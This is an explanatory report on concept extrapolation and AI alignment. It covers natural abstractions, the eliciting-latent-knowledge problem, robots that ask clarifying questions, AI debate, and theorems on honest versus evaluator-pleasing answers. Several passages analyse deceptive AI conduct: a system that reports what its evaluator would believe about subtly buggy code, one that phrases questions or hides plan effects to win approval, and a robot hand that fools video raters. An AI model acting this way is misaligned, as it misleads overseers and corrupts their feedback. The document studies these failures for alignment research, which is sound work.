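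However, developers sometimes want a surprising and consistent change. A company might fine-tune a model on varied customer questions so that it answers all of them in very plain language. If plain language produced the strongest direction in the weights, GRASP would remove the change the company wanted. The medical experiment depended heavily on the researchers' decision about what to keep. They counted bad medical advice as the task and harmful answers elsewhere as the side effect, though someone building a safe medical assistant would want neither. The researchers acknowledge that the two cannot be cleanly separated.

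The term "unsupervised" fits the search for the factor better than the decision to remove it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that users inspect the strongest direction and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether it is worth removing, so a person still does the identification step.

### Are some concepts natural?

A more ambitious hope is that the structure of the world narrows the choice of concept. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a few high-level summaries of a thing contain most of the information about it that is relevant elsewhere, and many kinds of learner will arrive at the same summaries. "Cow" is a good summary because anyone who knows that an animal is a cow can predict its diet, calls and offspring. "Cow until 2030 and camel afterwards" is harder to use and doesn't let anyone predict more.

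The best argument for the hypothesis is that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples. A child who has seen three cows usually applies the word correctly to a fourth, although infinitely many rules fit the first three. If every learner had to consider all those rules, conversation would be nearly impossible. Machines can also generalize from limited data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Implications of automated ontology identification* observes that image generators trained on a limited set of faces produce new faces and hardly anything else.

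Considering only natural concepts would greatly reduce the number of answers needed to find the intended labelling. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort 1,000 target photographs into two classes, so without any restriction, finding the intended one could take 1,000 yes-or-no answers. If only eight natural concepts fit the source data, three well-chosen answers are enough.

But the background is as natural a concept as the cow. Grassland has its own soil, climate and wildlife, and people had reasons to recognise it long before cameras existed. In an X-ray, a chest drain is arguably a more natural category than a collapsed lung, since the drain is a manufactured tube with sharp edges, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint. The LessWrong post itself says that "Reality has many joints". If "cow" and "grass" are equally natural, a prior based on naturalness gives them even odds, and by Bayes'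 rule unlabelled photographs don't change those odds. Naturalness can therefore help a great deal in detecting that two concepts diverge without showing which one was intended.

In the post's example, the organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then an experienced pilot arrived from abroad without the local licence. Until then, the licensed pilots had also been the experienced ones. Both are natural ways to classify pilots, and the organisers had to choose between them according to why they needed the distinction. A commenter replies that a system could at least notice that the two classifications no longer matched and decline to judge, and that some preference for natural concepts would stop it from sorting the pilots by first name. This seems right, and it describes the detection step.

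Naturalness also doesn't settle how far a concept extends. In the same discussion, one of the post's authors imagines a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its mirrored body could not use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original, and rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless. A system could not identify which of these changes matter without information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

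### Could a safe procedure teach itself the rest?

The post responds to the *Eliciting latent knowledge* report, and its main argument is about a procedure that extends its own training set. The procedure answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, which people can answer only in an *easy set* of cases. It must be guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

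We can then add the new "yes" cases to the easy set and run the procedure again. Every "yes" so far is correct, so the enlarged set contains no errors, and the procedure can extend it further. If it can always do so while any cases remain, it stops only when it answers every case correctly. Repeating a procedure that guaranteed one error-free extension would therefore produce a perfect classifier.

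The authors suspect that no such procedure is possible, though they looked for a formal proof and did not find one. A perfect classifier would have to extend human concepts to situations that nobody has thought about, which requires knowing what people value. The easy set contained only plain factual questions, so they ask where the information about values could have come from.

Commenters raised several objections to the argument. Some pointed out that real guarantees are never absolute and that errors accumulate. If each extension has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of having no errors falls below one half after 69 extensions. The authors suggested combining procedures trained on different sensors to make errors rarer, but that works only if the procedures don't make the same mistakes.

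Another commenter showed that a procedure can keep improving forever and still gain almost nothing useful. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short essays. The procedure can safely improve by deleting a space from the end of a slightly longer essay and judging the rest. The next round can handle two spaces at the end, then three, and so on. Every round adds correct answers, but the procedure never learns anything more about astrology.

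Two further objections concern the argument's assumptions. The post restricted the question to cases with a clear answer, so a perfect classifier for those cases would not need to resolve the ambiguous ones, where values matter most. The argument also assumes that the procedure can always find something useful for the next step, however large the easy set has become. One commenter considers this assumption the main source of the surprising conclusion, because it requires either that the easy set already contains all the information about the full set or that information appears from nowhere. The authors agree that repetition cannot beat a single ideal use of the original evidence, but reply that nobody knows how much information that evidence contains.

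The two-world argument helps to answer that last point. One commenter sketches a version with two settings that share the same easy set but have different correct answers for some case. A procedure that must be safe in both can answer "yes" only where *every* remaining concept gives "yes". Suppose the question is whether to label a photograph "cow", and the animal and background concepts both fit the easy set. The procedure can safely add a brown cow on grass, but both concepts predicted that label, so adding it eliminates neither, and the next round starts with the same two concepts. The procedure therefore never answers "yes" for the cow on sand, however many rounds it runs. A procedure that did reach the perfect classifier must have ruled out the background concept using a prior it had from the start.

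The paper objects that this reasoning would also make ordinary learning impossible, even though classifiers do learn to tell cats from dogs. But ordinary learning isn't guaranteed to be right. It works for cats and dogs because the classifier's inductive biases happen to favour the distinction that the people labelling the pictures had in mind.

### When a prior is good evidence

Goodman's idea of entrenchment suggests a way to predict whether a prior will suit the people who set the task. The prior is good evidence of what they meant if it summarises what people with similar purposes meant in earlier cases.

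Suppose a wildlife agency reviews 100 past projects in which the training photographs didn't show whether the intended concept was the animal or the background, and finds that it was the animal in 95 of them. If the next project is of the same kind and the two concepts disagree on 40% of target inputs, choosing the animal gives an expected error of 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. Suppose a land-survey office does the same review and finds that the animal was intended in only 10 of its 100 projects. With the same 40% disagreement, choosing the animal gives that office an expected error of 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

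| Record behind the prior | Share in which the animal was intended | Expected error from choosing the animal, for the same mix of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife agency | 95% | 2% |
| Land-survey office | 10% | 36% |
| Both together | 52.5% | 19% |

The last row shows why the purposes have to be similar. The combined record is twice as long as the agency's own, but it is almost useless for choosing because it averages over people who want different things.

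By this standard, a language model's prior should be fairly good for common tasks, since its training text contains many examples of what people wanted when they sorted comments or photographs. If researchers tune a preference for complex features on the Waterbirds benchmark, that preference is weaker evidence, because it reflects only what benchmark designers meant. A preference for short programs isn't based on anyone's purposes, which is why it can rank "wants whatever was done" above any sensible account of what a smoker wants.

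Records of this kind can also be wrong, and people can discover this by checking them against later projects. They contain the least information about tasks that nobody has set before. The paragliding organisers had sorted pilots many times, but they had no precedent for the first experienced pilot without a licence.

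## Asking people, and what their answers cannot settle

The paragliding organisers had no precedent for the foreign pilot, but a helper unsure what to do could have asked them. Asking works well when the question is easy. One choice between two images gave the CoinRun agent its goal, and a handful of labels is often enough to choose between DivDis's heads. In both cases people could see what the question was about and knew the answer.

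### A robot that asks about the laptop

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes another favourable case. A person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by guiding it through the movement several times. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot should behave differently in these two cases, but the demonstrations look the same.

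Methods that learn from demonstrations usually assume that people tend to choose movements that score well on what they care about. Merker and colleagues add a measure of attention for each feature of the movement:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the value of feature i (such as the distance to the laptop), θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Since θᵢ and βᵢ appear only as a product, demonstrations in which the product is zero can't show which of the two is zero.

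| Why the distance varied | Care (θ) | Attention (β) | Product | Product once the person attends to the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distraction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Drawing the person's attention to the laptop separates the two explanations, which more demonstrations of the old kind would not do.

The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. The same amount of variation can be high for one feature and low for another, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and compare the real variation with both. A language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature the person probably neglected, says it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It learns about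 the laptop from the new demonstrations and about everything else mostly from the old ones.

Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations in which they ignored one or two of the four features that mattered, then up to five more at the robot's request. The robot learned the right reward faster than one that asked about random features, and came close to one that was told in advance which features the demonstrators had neglected. The gain was smaller when the neglected feature was height above the table, because movements that did well on the other three features tended to do well on that one too.

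Merker and colleagues then tested three kinds of request with 12 people, using a real robot arm. They combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the learned reward improved on a scale with a range of 1.

| How the robot asked | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently move | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

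Naming the feature produced a statistically clear but small improvement, which depended on the robot having information about which feature each demonstration was about. Without that information, the reward got slightly worse (−0.017) even when the robot had named the feature. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The question therefore seems to have helped mainly by providing information for interpreting the demonstrations, and less by improving them. It didn't make the task feel noticeably easier, and five participants preferred hearing the feature named while five preferred seeing the robot's movement.

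The study also didn't test whether the question can distinguish indifference from distraction. The researchers told every participant that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. An indifferent person who was asked to focus on it might invent a preference to be helpful. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters at all, which seems sensible.

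The question the robot asked to resolve an ambiguity also had two reasonable readings. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they otherwise would have. Others kept the arm as far away as possible. The spread between participants was more than twice as large as with no guidance.

These problems are small because another question could fix them. The robot has a list of features with ordinary names, and the person knows how they want a cup carried past a laptop even if their first demonstrations didn't show it. More advanced systems may have neither named features nor a person who knows the answer.

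### Concepts that are hard to show to anyone

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is cautiously optimistic that a system could generate several hypotheses and detect when they conflict. He is more confused about what should happen next. In an advanced system, the two diverging concepts may both be enormously complicated abstractions with no human names. The programmer of an image classifier can show someone printed pictures, but it is much less clear what code would present such abstractions to a person.

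One solution is to leave that problem to the system, which is intelligent and already uses both concepts. But the system would have to be motivated to find out what the person really wants, and Byrnes points out that asking is then no longer a safeguard for that motivation.

Suppose the system's concept of "what the person wants" has itself split into "what the person would still want after thinking it over" and "what the person will say yes to". A system that pursues the second will phrase its questions to make a yes most likely. Its developers would then have a long record of human approval, which would look like evidence that the safeguard was working.

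Asking can still be useful despite this objection. If its motive is sound, the system can ask people to clear up confusion about other concepts, such as what counts as damage. But developers would need some other way to check the motive.

People seem able to choose between concepts they don't understand if they can judge the results, at least when the outcomes are simple enough to show in full. Someone who labels photographs for DivDis doesn't need to understand its prediction heads. The system could likewise show people two possible outcomes and ask which is better. But for a plan that affects a whole economy, someone has to decide which of its many effects to show, and a system with a bad motive could leave out the ones that matter.

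Another reply is to read the concepts directly from the network. Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, observes that learning other people's concepts by asking works only if they are honest, have a language and divide up the world in roughly the way we do. We have to guess animals' concepts from their behaviour. Del Rivo suggests that advanced interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might let us learn an AI's concepts from the inside. We would then not have to rely on the system's motives. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, Byrnes said it would be wonderful to understand everything such a system is thinking, but was pessimistic about whether we will.

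A third approach uses other AI systems to check the first system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) reviews work in which critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Because the critic may itself be untrustworthy, a second system can criticise it, which leads to debates between AI systems in front of a human judge. The safeguard then depends on the systems having opposed incentives, rather than on one system being trustworthy, and on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones. Lang and Forré report some support for this from reading-comprehension tasks, where the judge's question has a definite answer in a text.

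The system could also consult a simulated person with unlimited time to study the question. But deciding whether one cares about a strange new kind of mind takes the same sort of thinking as making sense of any other confusing topic. A simulation capable of that thinking would be a general intelligence with its own motives, which developers would also have to check.

Armstrong accepts much of this, calling human answers a stopgap and saying in the AXRP interview that relying on them is "ultimately not going to work". One of Armstrong's alternatives is to generalise human feedback in an idealised way. Armstrong acknowledges that this is also extrapolation, so the system would need a good concept of idealised feedback before it could use it to settle its other concepts.

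### What the system believes and what the evaluator would say

Sometimes the competing concepts are easy to describe and everyone agrees on which one they want, but feedback still can't select it. This is the difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem illustrated by the diamond in the vault.

Suppose developers train a system to say whether code is correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The system might learn to report what it believes about the code, or it might learn to be an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the engineer would conclude. These two candidates give the same answers about simple code, but different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

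Labelling the points where the candidates disagree makes things worse here. The evaluation simulator is defined as giving the answer the engineer would give, so it always matches the engineer's label. DivDis's procedure would therefore give the simulator a perfect score and choose it. The developers could say "we want the honest one", but that helps only if they already know which candidate is honest.

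*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (June 2026), proves two theorems about this problem. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. The paper shows that truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a good way to train an honest system, but the reward depends on what the evaluator thinks is true.

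The first theorem concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes* during training, meaning that for some training question, the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. In an invented example that shows how a learnable mistake differs from a random one, the system is 90% sure that a piece of code is faulty, and it earns a reward if its answer matches an engineer's.

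| How the engineer errs | Chance that the engineer says "faulty" | Answer with the highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels 10% of all code at random | 82% | "Faulty" |
| Misses this kind of bug four times in five, and makes no other mistakes | 18% | "Correct" |

Random mistakes make the reward less reliable but don't change the best answer. In the second row, a system that answers honestly is rewarded only 18% of the time. Every system that gets the maximum reward in training must therefore call this code correct while believing it is faulty. By the theorem, if there are learnable mistakes, every fully capable system is dishonest. More training on the same feedback can't help, because a system could stay honest about such code only if its training stopped before it reached the maximum reward.

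The second theorem assumes perfect feedback. Suppose the engineer checks only short programs during training and gets every one right. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" then earn the same reward. Later, the system reviews a million-line program with a bug the engineer would miss. A system that had pursued the second goal would have a flawless training record and would now call the program correct.

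According to the theorem, training may produce this system if training is *indifferent* between equally capable systems, meaning that it could return either one as far as the developers know. The result requires only one kind of situation outside the training data in which the evaluator would err. A stricter pass mark doesn't help, because both systems pass. The reasoning resembles the two-world argument, with "the truth" and "the engineer's opinion" in place of "cow" and "grass".

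### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem shows that training *may* produce the evaluation simulator, but not how likely that is. It would still apply to a procedure that produced an honest system 99 times out of 100. Real training also has biases, such as a bias toward simplicity. That bias would favour honesty if reporting one's beliefs is simpler than simulating an engineer, but it could just as well favour the simulator.

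The result also applies only to training that depends on the system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability to give feedback on what happens inside the system, which might distinguish two systems that give identical answers. They don't offer a method.

Another possibility is to give the evaluator better tools. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle identified it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a program that exposed every bug would let the engineer check answers they now have to take on trust. If the evaluator were right in every situation, inside and outside training, the theorem would no longer apply. But Friedl and colleagues think people will probably never be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

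Economists have designed rules that make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, you do best by bidding what the object is worth to you. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. AI developers can't rely on such incentives alone, because they want a system that also answers honestly after training, when no reward depends on the answer.

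The theorems generously assume that the system and its developers share one list of variables, with the same names, and that the system never misreads its inputs. The first theorem also relies on an earlier result that holds for almost all problems with a single decision, provided that the decision doesn't affect the situation it is about. Code review meets this condition because a verdict on a piece of code normally doesn't change the code, but the condition fails for a system that can tamper with the vault's cameras. The second theorem doesn't need this condition.

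Assuming a shared list of variables makes the problem easier, so the assumption strengthens the second result. Without that assumption, even honesty is hard to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world. Byrnes's inscrutable concepts raise the same difficulty in reverse, because people have no counterpart for the system's concepts.

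### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

The first theorem depends on rewarding the system for matching the evaluator's judgement. Lang and Forré propose instead using the evaluator's feedback as evidence about what the evaluator values, given what they *believed* they were looking at.

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they gave it positive feedback. A system that treats this feedback as accurate learns to put its hand in front of the ball. If we know what the evaluators believed, we can instead conclude that they value grasping and reward the robot for grasping.

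In Lang and Forré's model, a person rates an item by adding up the features they believe it has, each multiplied by how much they like or dislike it:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (weight of feature).

To calculate the item's real value, we apply the same weights to the *actual* strengths. We don't know the weights, but the ratings give one equation for each item, so we may be able to solve for the weights if we know what the person believed.

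One of their examples uses code with four features. The table gives the strengths they use. This report adds ratings for an engineer who gives a security vulnerability a weight of −5, a syntax error −2, simplicity 1 and validity 3.

| Code | Vulnerability (as believed) | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
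| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Code D contains a vulnerability, but the engineer missed it. From the first four ratings alone, we can work out every weight except the one for vulnerabilities. The engineer never believed that any of this code had a vulnerability, so the ratings would be the same whether the engineer hated vulnerabilities or loved them.

Adding E solves the problem. D's rating gives validity a weight of 3. E differs from D only in that the engineer noticed its vulnerability and rated it −2, so the vulnerability's weight must be −2 − 3 = −5. We can then give D its correct value of −2, even though the engineer still thinks it is fine. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the value of everything the system might do if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they have seen.

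Modeling the engineer's beliefs is an attractive reply to the first theorem. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern, a system rewarded for agreement can exploit it, but a system that models the engineer's beliefs can use it to correct the mistakes. This works only if the engineer notices each kind of flaw at least some of the time.

It also requires the right model of what the engineer believed. Suppose we have only the first four ratings and wrongly assume that the engineer noticed the vulnerability in D. The equations then give vulnerabilities a weight of zero, and we would conclude that the engineer doesn't mind them. The first four ratings can't reveal this error, but the rating for E would, because D and E would have the same believed features but different ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann's smoker presents a similar difficulty, since what we infer about someone's wishes depends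 on what we assume about their mistakes.

Lang and Forré suggest getting the beliefs from AI systems. A highly capable model's internal activity would supply the features that an item actually has. A second version of the model would represent only what the evaluator understands. Developers would train a simple scoring rule on the second version to predict people's ratings, then apply the same rule to the first.

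To make the second version, developers could show the model only what the evaluator saw, instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable stage of its training. Showing it less is enough only if the evaluator's problem is missing information. If the evaluator is an engineer who can see the whole program but doesn't understand it, developers need one of the other two methods. But an instruction might change the model's answers without changing its internal activity, which could still reflect the bug that the engineer missed. Lang and Forré call the construction of this second version their "most precarious assumption", and their paper is theoretical and doesn't test it.

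### When there may be no answer

Lang and Forré's engineer has definite weights, even if nobody knows them. The term "intended concept" similarly implies that the people who supplied the labels have a rule in mind that covers every possible input, but for some concepts there may be no such rule.

Armstrong uses "liberty" to show how a concept can lack a rule for settling some cases. Suppose someone genetically engineers a humanoid species that strongly wants to be enslaved but doesn't enjoy it. Freeing them against their will violates liberty if the word means living as one chooses, but leaving them enslaved violates it if the word means that nobody is anybody's property. People who have used the word correctly all their lives may never have had to decide between these meanings.

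In the AXRP interview, Filan asked what it takes for a concept to have only one extrapolation. Armstrong answered that the easiest case is when the old concept approximated a more fundamental one, as often happens in physics.

| Concept | What changed | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Someone paints it a new colour | One |
| Inertial mass | Relativity replaced Newton's physics | One |
| Temperature | Physics and the study of sensation developed separately | Two: a physical quantity, and how hot something feels |
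| Air and fire as elements | Modern science replaced the ancient theory | None, in Armstrong's view |

Armstrong added that physics may be misleading, because scientists may have discarded other possible successors. Filan objected to the last example, since people still talk about air and mostly agree about what it is. Armstrong replied by asking about earth, and whether the gas on another planet would count as air. Both seem to be right about different cases. The everyday word survived because everyday cases didn't change, but people no longer have the theory they once used to apply it elsewhere.

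Similarly, whether a moral or legal concept has one obvious extension depends partly on which cases happen to exist. Armstrong thinks that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where that line is less clear. Human rights would be harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive.

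Armstrong's favourite success, the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, is an awkward example for anyone who hopes to settle such questions by asking people. Armstrong concedes at least some contradiction between what the authors wrote, what they intended and where the idea ended up. If someone had asked them in 1776 whether women should vote, most would presumably have said no. That answer would have correctly identified the concept they intended, but ruled out the extension that most people now think is right.

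It is also hard to say what makes an extrapolation right. Armstrong points out that we judge whether a concept has extended well by our values, which have to be extended too. Armstrong doesn't believe human value has a true essence, and concludes that no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or fail. On this view, legal equality was distilled from many conflicting feelings about fairness, and people who started again from the same feelings might arrive at something quite different.

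Conitzer asks how humans could have been aligned with ants in a way that the ants could consider successful. The essay presents imagined memoirs by humans who are aligned with ants in various ways. In the first, the narrator is building a bridge for the colony, then runs to spear an anteater with little thought for their own safety. Conitzer argues that none of these versions is completely satisfactory. Ants have interests, but they presumably have nothing like a view about most of what humans can do.

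People can answer a question that has no settled answer, but they may be making a decision rather than reporting one they had already made. Such decisions can depend heavily on wording. Armstrong says that the way a story is told can make almost any behaviour look fair or unfair. A hundred people might then give the same label only because they all heard the same version.

One precaution is to ask the same question in several ways. Suppose 80% of people choose the first meaning of liberty when the question emphasises the species' wishes, but only 30% do when it emphasises the power of the species' owners. Random labelling mistakes would not produce such a gap, so the system should treat the case as undecided instead of averaging the answers. Answers that stayed the same across wordings would be better evidence that people have a view, though those people could still share a prejudice.

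This adds to Byrnes's worry about letting an advanced system work out how to ask. People who already have a definite answer may later notice that a badly worded question led them to give the wrong one. But if they had no answer until the system asked, its wording may have determined their answer, and there would be no earlier intention to check the result against.
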